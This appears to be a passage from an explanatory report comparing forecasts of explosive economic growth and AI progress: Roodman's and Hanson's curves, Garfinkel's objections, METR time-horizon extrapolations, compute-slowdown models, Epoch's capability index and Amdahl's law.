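The model depends on people turning extra output into extra workers. They did so for most of history, as Davidson notes, but this stopped when richer people began having fewer children. An economy can still buy more machines, but with the same number of workers, each new machine adds less than the last. If capital has a weight of 0.3 in production, doubling it raises output by only 23%.

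AI could change this. If an AI system could do everything a human worker does, companies could buy it like any other machine. Building more data centres and power stations would then enlarge the workforce without a twenty-year wait for children to grow up. Doubling both the machines and the AI workers would double output. If K is the combined stock of both and A is the level of technology, output is A·K. If people reinvest a share s of output, K grows at the rate s·A. This growth is exponential if A is fixed, but some of the AI workers would do research, which would raise A and therefore the growth rate.

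This argument is strongest if AI can replace people in nearly every kind of work. If some essential tasks still need people, the supply of people will continue to limit growth. The argument also depends on companies being able to keep building chips and power stations as fast as they can pay for them.

Roodman calls AI "the most plausible channel" for another economic explosion because computers already carry out their basic operations a million times faster than the brain does, and researchers are getting better at making them work like brains. He thinks this could open up major new kinds of production.

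Davidson accepts that AI could restore the old feedback, but he thinks Roodman's model can't predict when AI will arrive, because it treats the feedback as if it had never stopped. The model's date for explosive growth, around 2043, assumes that more output leads to more workers, which won't be true again until something like advanced AI exists. The date therefore doesn't support the argument, made by some people, that advanced AI must be due by then because only AI could cause explosive growth.

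Roodman and Davidson also disagree about what economic theory supports. Roodman argues that accelerating growth is easy to explain and that steady growth is the puzzle. Some economists attribute steady growth to a steadily growing population, but American population growth has fallen to about a quarter of its rate in the 1820s, while income per person has kept growing at much the same pace. Davidson held a similar view at first but came to prefer an explanation like Jones's, in which each advance is harder than the last. On this account, growth sped up while more output meant more people, and it has been steady since because the number of researchers has grown roughly exponentially. If population stops growing, economic growth should gradually slow.

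I think Davidson has the better argument, because his explanation covers the last century as well as the long acceleration before it. He still thinks Roodman's model is useful as a sign that growth could speed up dramatically, and as some indication of how fast the economy could grow if it again had as many workers as its output could support. The model is a much weaker guide to how fast an AI economy would grow, because people can copy an AI, and running one may take far fewer resources than supporting a person. AI research may also run into diminishing returns at a different rate.

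### Explosion and collapse

Roodman's model with several inputs can also end in collapse. In one simulation he added natural resources as an input. Sunlight increases the remaining resources by 0.1% a year, and production uses them up in proportion to output. At first the slow growth of resources helps the economy and brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. But when output takes off, depletion outpaces renewal and resources run down almost at once. Output then falls to zero because production needs every input.

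The collapse happens because growth destroys something that production needs. If resources are merely fixed, growth slows somewhat, but the economy still explodes. Roodman hopes the collapse scenario is unrealistic, since as disaster approaches, the people in the model keep investing and polluting at the same rates, whereas real people might change course. But it shows that a model can reproduce the long acceleration of the past without predicting infinite output.

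He gives other reasons why output won't become infinite. For example, new inventions take time to spread, while his equations assume they spread instantly. Allowing for the delay removes the infinity, but output could still become enormous.

Roodman presents the fit as a challenge to the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population levels off and poor countries catch up with rich ones. He doesn't say that the fit should replace that expectation, and he doesn't predict an explosion in 2047. He concludes from the mathematics that the world economy is less stable than it has looked over the last two centuries, so output could surge, crash or do some of both. He doesn't know whether the slower growth of recent decades is permanent or a pause that could last a century.

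## Hanson's growth modes and other curves through the same record

Roodman's smooth curve fits badly around the nineteenth-century burst of growth. About twenty years before Roodman, Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky, fitted a curve with bursts in it. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) divides the last two million years into hunting, farming and industrial growth modes. Each mode has a constant doubling time, and growth speeds up only while one mode is overtaking another.

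### The three modes

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output, most of them from the economic historian Brad DeLong (1998). He first modeled output as a sum of exponential terms, each growing at its own rate from the beginning, so a fast term starts out negligible and eventually becomes the largest. Four terms matched the data with an average error of 1.8%. But one of them, which doubled every 58 years, did not correspond to any obvious era and was necessary only because the industrial revolution was so gradual.

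He preferred a formula with three terms and an adjustable transition. If x is the size of the old mode and y the size of the new one,

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is a plain sum. The higher a is, the sharper the switch. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson found this plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farms.

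| Mode | Doubling time with three terms | Doubling time with four terms |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed | none | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

World output took about 15 years to double when Hanson wrote, much longer than the 6.3 years in the three-term fit. He explained that the economy was still in a slow transition, and that the industrial mode would not overtake the farming mode until 2020.

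The three-term curve had an average error of 1.7%. The best hyperbola had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. However, the three-term curve had an advantage in this comparison because its formula has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has at most three.

### A sudden change from exponential parts

In the three-term fit, farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Hanson took a third ratio from animal evolution. The largest animal brains doubled in size roughly every 34 million years, and the hunting economy grew about 150 times as fast. He assumed that the next mode would grow faster than industry by a similar ratio. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three ratios gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks.

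This curve has no jumps. When sectors are simply added together, the economy's growth rate is the average of their growth rates, weighted by size. Suppose a new sector doubles every two weeks inside an economy that doubles every 15 years. Twenty weeks before the two are equal in size, the new sector is about a thousandth of the old one and adds less than two percentage points to annual growth. Ten weeks later it adds more than fifty points. When the two are equal, the whole economy is growing fast enough to double in four weeks. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, because no four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling.

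The transition takes longer when a is low. Hanson gave an example with a 2.3-week doubling time and a transition as gradual as the one to industry. In his example, growth picks up noticeably in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

If the new sector grew more slowly, takeoff would be more gradual. In a comment on later work, Christiano imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every one or two years. When it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds about ten. He thought this would probably still count as a slow takeoff by his definition.

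According to Hanson, a faster mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology before it can start. He suggested that computers able to replace most human labour might start the next one.

### What two transitions can support

The estimate of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is less certain than it looks, because only two of the three ratios come from the human economy. If those two are random draws from one bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard 95% range for a third draw puts the next doubling time between an hour and a half and seven years. Growth at the upper end of that range would be slower than in the industrial mode.

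The choice of formula matters just as much. With four terms instead of three, the same method gives possible doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an early announcement of the work, put the next doubling time between one month and four years. The abstract of the December 2000 version says the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

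Hanson's dates for the next growth mode are even less certain. If industry multiplies output by as much as hunting or farming did before the next mode replaces it, that mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, before he finished the paper. Using the growth in brain size instead gives 2072, and another way of measuring a mode's length gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

Hanson tested the curves by refitting them to data up to 1900. The four-term curve predicted 35-fold growth in output by 2000, and the actual growth was 37-fold. The three-term curve predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020, although its doubling time for industry hardly changed. This is a respectable result for a mode that had already begun, but it doesn't show that the method can predict one that hasn't started.

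### Roodman's objections

Roodman questioned two newer prehistoric population figures that Hanson had used in place of older ones. One came from genetic evidence, which measures only the breeding population that people today descend from and so may leave out others alive at the time. The other was an estimate of half a million people by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss. But multiplying the land area and population density that Weiss gave produces 9.65 million, and when Roodman asked him about this, Weiss readily assumed that he had made a mistake.

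This may not change the ratios much. The older figures, 125,000 people in 1 million BC and 4 million in 10,000 BC, imply a doubling time of about 200,000 years, close to Hanson's.

Roodman's theoretical objection is more serious. Taken literally, a sum of exponentials implies that the industrial economy already existed two million years ago but was too small to notice. With a 15-year doubling time, the industrial term in 4700 BC would have been about 10⁻¹³² of its size in 1903, far less than one person's output. Hanson's idea of a minimum scale avoids this absurdity, but it isn't part of the equation he fitted. Roodman also objected that Hanson, like most others in this field, had not stated how the errors should behave if his curve were right. Without that, one cannot calculate how much more probable the data are under one curve than another.

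Roodman also fitted his hyperbola to DeLong's series from 10,000 BC to 2000. He estimated B at 0.52 and the median date of explosion at 2022, compared with 2031 using his own series up to 2000. So a long hyperbola and a sequence of modes can both be fitted to much the same figures.

The two curves are also more similar than they look. In Hanson's fit, output doubled about nine times during the hunting mode, and the growth rate then doubled about eight times. Output doubled nearly eight times during the farming mode, and the growth rate then doubled about seven times. In the growth equation, that corresponds to a B of roughly 0.9. If modes kept following this pattern, a mode in which output doubled every two weeks would give way to one in which it doubled every two or three hours, and infinitely many modes would fit into a finite time. Roodman concludes that Hanson's approach also leads to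 a singularity. Hanson didn't expect an endless series, and thought growth would reach physical limits within a few decades of the next mode.

### How ancient output figures are made

Both parts of an ancient output figure, population and income per person, are uncertain.

Most long population series draw on the same few books, whose estimates came from scattered censuses and from the number of people that a given kind of farming could feed. Later authors copied or adjusted those figures, so the estimates are not independent. They rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplied most of Kremer's and Roodman's early figures, half-jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky." A database that climate researchers use puts the error at 25% either way for 1700, 75% for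 AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

DeLong estimated income from a pattern in data from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, when each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He applied this relationship to population growth back to 1 million BC. Roodman doubts that it held so early, when people were not yet escaping subsistence as they were in the period the data came from. DeLong estimated that income per person rose from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000, but Maddison later estimated that it fell from $467 to $453.

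Roodman's own series assumes that income rose in step with population between the dates for which he had estimates. As a result, it shows world income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer.

Both methods therefore assume part of Kremer's theory about population and income. Neither creates a hyperbola by itself, because if population had grown at a constant rate, both would give output that also grew at a constant rate. But DeLong's method exaggerates any acceleration in population, because it raises its income estimates whenever population growth rises. The evidence for a long acceleration therefore ultimately comes from the population figures.

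DeLong also adjusted the modern end of the curve. He estimated that people now spend about three-quarters of their money on goods that did not exist in 1800, and he multiplied growth in output per person since then by four, a factor he said he chose "somewhat arbitrarily". Hanson used the adjusted series, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth and so makes the industrial mode look faster. Even with that addition, Roodman's figures imply growth of about 4.4% a year from 2000 to 2019, while Hanson's three-term formula gives a little over 5%. The recent slowdown is therefore a problem for Hanson's modes as well as for the hyperbola.

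### Garfinkel's single break

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that there may have been no long acceleration. He finds it more plausible that growth was slow and irregular for thousands of years, then rose to its modern rate over a few centuries after a barrier fell or a new feedback began.

Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. When he fitted the growth equation to population estimates up to 1700, the range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1 and includes 0, the value for exponential growth. Garfinkel put little weight on this result because the data are so poor. Roodman replied that any B above zero leads to a singularity, so ruling out B = 1 doesn't settle the question, and Garfinkel agreed.

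The evidence for early acceleration depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. Christiano pointed out that if population grew fivefold between then and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. The standard estimates show a rise of only about 40-fold, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold rise, which is not far from the estimates given how uncertain they are. An error well within the database's margin for AD 1 could produce that difference. Roodman checked his ancient data by raising or lowering all the early figures together, which doesn't test for an error in the AD 1 figure alone.

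Garfinkel also looked at radiocarbon evidence, which archaeologists use to estimate past populations by counting the dated remains from each period. It shows bursts of population growth in different regions at different times, often around the start of intensive farming. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance that this evidence is useless for deciding which theory is right. Christiano trusted it even less, because people may leave behind different amounts of material when they change their way of life.

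His case for a single break rests partly on what economic historians say about the causes of growth. In China between AD 200 and 1800, much of the growth seems to have come from new crops, reclaimed land and wider markets, and little from machines. Before people used fossil fuels, they got nearly all their energy from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned. Removing that limit on energy could have raised growth even if growth had not been accelerating before.

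The industrial revolution also began in one small part of the world. China had about thirty times as many people as Britain, but Britain produced a disproportionate share of the key inventions. This fits poorly with Kremer's theory, although the theory makes predictions only for the world as a whole.

### The replies to Garfinkel

Christiano accepted most of the criticism of the early data but thought it changed little, because throwing out the figures for AD 1 to 1500 removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration without providing any for a break. The best data begin around 1500 and show the growth rate rising over several centuries. Three exponentials fit that period badly and need more adjustable parameters.

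Garfinkel answered that a break lasting a few centuries would look much like a long acceleration. The spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas also boosted population after 1500, which makes it harder to see any underlying trend. The data since 1500 therefore cannot show which of the two occurred.

They also disagreed about how growth should behave if it has many causes. Garfinkel had listed changes in energy, transport, education, finance, politics, attitudes and science. Christiano argued that so many causes would normally change at different times, and that growth should therefore rise smoothly. Garfinkel replied that they did change within the same few centuries and probably affected one another. The economic historian Robert Allen, for instance, thinks that growing trade raised English wages, and that high wages and cheap coal then made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines.

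Anton Howes, a historian of the industrial revolution, added that any single invention boosts growth only until everyone has adopted it. Growth looks steady when new inventions arrive often enough. A great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have shown up in total output, because most of the economy was farming.

Neither side can settle the matter with the existing data. Growth was certainly much faster in 1900 than in 1500, but nobody knows whether it was faster in 1500 than in 3000 BC. This uncertainty removes much of the support for a particular date such as 2047, but does less to rule out another acceleration. Roodman thought growth may well have risen in episodes, and put significant weight on all of them being in the past. Garfinkel saw less reason than before to expect an explosion, but he thought that if growth had jumped twice in history, a forecaster with no other information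 should put the chance of another jump above 50%.

Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, similarly argues that distinct growth modes would weaken but not overturn the case for explosive growth this century. He calls Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess, though he sees no strong reason for modes to follow a regular pattern.

### The steady recent record

Most economists forecast from a much shorter but better record. Income per person in the United States has grown by close to 2% a year for about 150 years, and Roodman puts the average since 1820 at 1.7%. At 2%, income doubles every 35 years. Growth stayed near that rate through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers.

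A hyperbola cannot reproduce this record. If American income per person had started at 1.7% growth in 1820 and followed the growth equation with B at 0.55, it would have become infinite in about 1927. Roodman had a similar problem when he fitted his model to income per person in France, which he used as a long record of a leading economy. In the fitted model, the typical simulated history exploded by 6600 BC.

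Steady growth in a rich country is compatible with past acceleration. Davidson argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the broken link between output and population explains both. He doesn't think 120 years of steady growth is enough to rule out another acceleration. Those 120 years also show that large technological changes can happen without raising the growth rate, so a forecast of explosive growth needs a reason why AI would be different.

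### Curves and windows

Even forecasters who agree on a hyperbola get different dates for infinite growth when they fit it to different periods of history. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, data from about AD 1 to 500 give a date between 1700 and 2000. Data from 500 to 1000 give about 2100, and data from 1300 to 1950 give the late twentieth century. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted another faster-than-exponential curve to population and output and got 2052, give or take ten years.

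The four main readings differ in both the curve and the data behind it:

| Reading | Data window | Curve | Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | World output from 10,000 BC to 2019 | Growth rate rises smoothly with output (B about 0.55) | Median date of infinite output is 2047, so growth must become extreme or the equation must fail first | Reliable ancient data with no acceleration before 1500, or more decades in which output rises and its growth rate does not |
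| Sequence of modes | World output from 2 million BC to 2000 | Three exponentials, with speed-ups of about 250-fold and 140-fold | A new mode, possibly this century, that doubles output every week or two | Reliable data showing steady acceleration within the farming era, or a next transition with a very different speed-up |
| Single break | World output and population from 10,000 BC to the present, with little trust in figures before 1500 | Slow, irregular growth, then one rise over a few centuries | No date; another break is possible, but the curve gives no reason to expect one | Reliable evidence that growth was already speeding up thousands of years before industry |
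| Steady recent rate | United States income per person over about 150 years | Exponential growth at about 2% a year | Income per person keeps doubling about every 35 years | Growth in the richest countries that stays well above 2% for decades, or falls well below it |

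## METR's time horizons, extended by three different curves

The last of the four fitted curves tracks AI itself, using time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. These measurements cover only about seven years, while the population and output figures cover thousands of years but are mostly estimates. Forecasters have extended METR's record in three ways. Assuming a constant doubling time gives an exponential, assuming shrinking doubling times gives a curve that could reach infinity in 2028, and tying growth to the supply of computing power gives a slowdown.

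### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in programming and machine learning. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a trading simulator run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

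METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Researchers estimated the remaining 21 task lengths themselves. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, so a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% could do only tasks of up to 10 to 15 minutes with 80% success.

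A two-hour horizon measures how much human work, done in sequence, a model can replace, not how long it can work alone, according to a note by one of the paper's main authors (METR, 2026). The model's 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average across those tasks. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

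The measured horizon also depends on whom METR times. On problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Horizons would be much shorter if METR measured them against experienced staff. But this choice affects the forecast less than the doubling time does. Kwa and colleagues start from a 39-minute horizon that doubles every 218 days, which would reach a month of work in 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon adds 0.6 years to that forecast, while doubling the doubling time adds 4.8 years.

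### The series and its limit

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. Over that period, horizons doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. But o3 was well above the trend line, which suggested that progress had sped up.

Newer measurements strengthened that suggestion. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses an enlarged set of 228 tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole record, but only 89 days for models since 2024. It lists a horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later.

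METR then found an error in its curve fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. That is only about a third of a doubling, so by a rough calculation it would lengthen the 89 days to about 93.

Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) puts it at 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts it at roughly four months.

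METR's tasks have become too easy for it to continue the series reliably. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR had human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in the enlarged set. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even the enlarged set "nearly saturated". In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but said they were not robust. METR also skips some releases because it lacks staff time, so its chart is not a complete record of the strongest models.

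### Constant and shrinking doubling times

The simplest forecast keeps the doubling time constant. With a doubling time of 207 days, Kwa and colleagues expected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around the middle of 2029. They chose a month partly because new employees often need about that long to learn their job and start being useful.

That forecast soon looked too cautious. In early 2026, a METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the old trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Mythos Preview already had a horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring. If horizons double every 89 days, they grow 17-fold in a year.

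The second kind of forecast makes each doubling shorter than the last. Suppose the first takes 89 days and each one after it takes 10% less time. The total is

89 + 80.1 + 72.1 + 64.9 + … = 89/(1 − 0.9) = 890 days

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 890 days. This is hyperbolic growth with B at about 0.15, well below the 0.55 that Roodman fitted to world output. The horizon becomes infinite this soon only because the first doubling is so short.

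Each curve in the table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon in November 2025, and the dates are calculated from that one point.

| Doubling time | Horizon of one working month | Horizon of one working year | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | September 2028 | September 2030 | never |
| Four months | July 2027 | October 2028 | never |
| 89 days | February 2027 | December 2027 | never |
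| 89 days, then 10% shorter each time | November 2026 | May 2027 | May 2028 |

The date when the time horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and how quickly later doubling times shrink. A model with a one-second horizon would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as a model with a five-hour horizon if both started with an 89-day doubling time that shrank at the same rate. A forecaster's choice of this curve therefore largely determines the date, regardless of what today's models can do.

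An infinite time horizon is less absurd than infinite output because it doesn't require infinite capability. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do everything human experts can do would have an infinite horizon by definition, since there would be no longest task it could do. The curve therefore reaches infinity at roughly human-level ability, which is where takeoff starts. A horizon forecast is mainly evidence about when takeoff will start, and only indirect evidence about how long it will last.

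### The dispute over AI 2027

The best-known forecast with shrinking doubling times accompanied *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters built a model that included the curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland gave a 45% chance that doubling times would shrink. The group's later models also allow for this.

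One reason the forecasters gave is that going from one-month to two-month projects may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day projects. If so, later doublings should be easier. The forecasters acknowledged that this impression comes from human work and may not carry over to AI. Another reason is that a fully human-level AI would have an infinite horizon, so if one ever arrives, horizons must eventually outgrow any exponential. But horizons could follow an exponential until shortly before then, so this doesn't show that doubling times are already shrinking by a steady percentage.

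AI could also speed up AI research. Kwa and colleagues expect this to matter once horizons reach tens of hours. Lifland left this effect out of the 45% because the model added it separately.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger titotal objected that so few data points cannot justify the accelerating curve, since very different curves pass through them. Lifland released a revised model shortly before the critique appeared, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, the author recalls trying out the forecast's code and setting the chance of acceleration to about zero because the curve looked suspicious.

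Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed that titotal had found some mistakes, for which they paid a $500 bounty, but denied that these overturned the forecast's main conclusion. He also defended publishing an imperfect model, because it shows readers where a forecast comes from and gives others something to improve. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the disagreement to how closely a forecasting curve needs to match past data, and finds titotal too strict in several places.

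Other defenders said the forecast was used only to check that the story fit existing trends. This is a weak defence of the curve, because someone who sets several parameters by hand can make almost any story fit a trend.

The accelerating curve matches the record fairly well. Extended backwards from Claude Opus 4.5, with each earlier doubling taking longer than the one after it, the curve puts a one-hour horizon in March 2025 (the model with that horizon came out in February 2025), a 3.5-minute horizon in July 2023 (the model came out in March 2023) and a two-second horizon in July 2018 (the model came out in February 2019). A constant 89-day doubling time would put the two-second horizon in September 2022, more than three years too late.

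But a slow exponential up to 2024 followed by a faster one would also fit. Both curves describe the past well, but they differ in whether the speed-up continues. METR reports that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did, though that doesn't rule out a gentler acceleration. Kwa and colleagues left out more flexible curves because, with only 12 leading models, such curves would probably fit the noise.

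### A forecast tied to computing power

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how horizons would change if computing power grew more slowly. Developers have increased their computing power by roughly the same percentage each year since 2018, and they may not be able to afford that for much longer.

In their model, the horizon Y depends on training compute C (the number of calculations used to train a model) multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A:

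Y = F(A·C)

Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power, E. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. This β is unrelated to the one in METR's success curve. If E grows steadily, A's growth rate settles at λ/β times E's.

Now suppose training and experiments each keep the same share of total computing power, which grows at rate g. Training compute then grows at g and algorithms improve at (λ/β)·g, so

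growth rate of Y = ε·(1 + λ/β)·g

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, which makes the growth rate of Y about 0.89g. In OpenAI's data from 2018 to 2025, horizons and computing power did grow at nearly the same rate. If growth in computing power halves, growth in horizons halves too.

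They tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but use the same algorithms. If ε is constant, a graph of horizon against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. However, the graph levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

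The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. Under this forecast, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies.

The harder milestone is delayed more because more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown. If growth halves, a horizon that was one year away takes two years, and one that was three years away takes six. The delays are also longer if extra computing power brings diminishing returns. In a version that allows for this, a one-week horizon at 50% success is delayed by seven years, compared with two in the main version.

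This forecast extrapolates a trend and predicts a slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues extrapolate the inputs to AI progress as well as its results, and use equations to link the two. The inputs are expected to grow more slowly.

The link assumes that computing power, not the number of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving the growth of computing power would still cut horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. But the assumption also rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, because it implies that AIs doing research could not speed up progress. Whitfill and colleagues say their model would stop applying if such an explosion began.

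The faster doubling since 2024 is also a problem for the model. Its derivation assumes that time horizons and computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If horizon growth sped up while computing power kept growing at its old rate, the two are not simply proportional.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, suggests that the fast pace is due to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. As long as reinforcement learning uses a small share of a developer's computing power, the amount it uses can grow much faster than the total. This can't continue once the share is large, so the post predicts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027.

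If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they would reach one month in July 2027. That is before growth in OpenAI's computing power is projected to slow, so the slowdown would probably come too late to delay the one-month horizon. A slowdown in 2028 would then delay only longer horizons or higher success rates.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index still works for models too capable for METR's tasks to measure. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

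The change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. According to Epoch AI's analysis of data up to September 2026, the best score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning model was released in September 2024. Earlier kinds of models improved by 6 points a year.

Epoch AI's index behaves roughly like a logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on the index is comparable to a constant doubling time for horizons. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, the index should have curved upwards. The record score rose at 14.8 points a year from September 2024 to August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from then until June 2026. On the curve that reaches infinity in May 2028, the record would have risen nearly 40% faster in the second period than in the first.

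That is weak evidence against continued acceleration. The faster pace would have added nearly five points to the June record, and the record score is uncertain by about three points either way. The comparison also assumes that one index point always stands for the same number of doublings, which nobody has established.

### How far the data separate the curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on the index, the logarithm of METR's horizons and a combined mathematics score. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier models, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added another model and repeated the process. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across the three measures, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each.

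Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, built from machine-learning puzzles. Models get five attempts at each puzzle and no outside tools, conditions unlike those developers have been training for. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

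METR's measurements are also noisy over short periods. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and the clearly better Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, yet *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the error ranges of their time horizons overlap substantially. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range the best models passed through in 2025. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

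More tasks of the same length would not have helped much to distinguish the curves. The curve with a constant 89-day doubling time and the one with a shrinking doubling time reach 16 hours, the limit of METR's reliable range, within about four days of each other in April 2026. Six months after their common start, they are only 9% apart, which is less than the largest corrections METR made in March. After a year, the curve with the shrinking doubling time is nearly twice as high, but by then both are far beyond 16 hours. The slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues forecast would not appear until about 2028.

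Recent data show that progress in programming and mathematics has been faster since 2024 than the old seven-month doubling implied, but they can't establish whether doubling times are still shrinking. The steadiness of Epoch AI's index is only mild evidence that they are not. For now, the choice between the three curves depends on what drives the growth, especially how much AI speeds up AI research and how long developers can keep adding computing power at the present rate.

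## Amdahl's law and the partly automated research laboratory

Amdahl's law, the first of the four causal models, gives the overall speed-up of a job when only part of it is made faster. It comes from a 1967 argument by the computer designer Gene Amdahl about machines with many processors. Extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time. If steps that must run one after another take up 5% of the running time, the program can never run more than 20 times as fast, however many processors it has. Forecasters apply the same arithmetic to research laboratories where AI does some of the steps and people do the rest.

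### The formula

Suppose a project takes a year. Let p be the share of that year spent on work that AI can speed up, and let s be the factor by which AI speeds it up. That work now takes p/s of a year and the rest still takes 1 − p, so

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding is 30% of research time and AI makes it ten times as fast, research goes 1/(0.7 + 0.03) = 1.37 times as fast. If coding becomes instantaneous, research goes 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast, which is only about 4% faster than with the tenfold speedup.

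The share of code that AI writes is easily mistaken for p, the share of the original research time that AI automates. If coding used to take 30% of the time and AI instantly writes 80% of the code, p is 0.24 and research goes 1.32 times as fast. People must also check what the AI has written. If AI did all the coding instantly, research would go 1.43 times as fast, but this falls to 1.25 if the extra checking takes a tenth as long as the original project.

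### Faster coding and faster research

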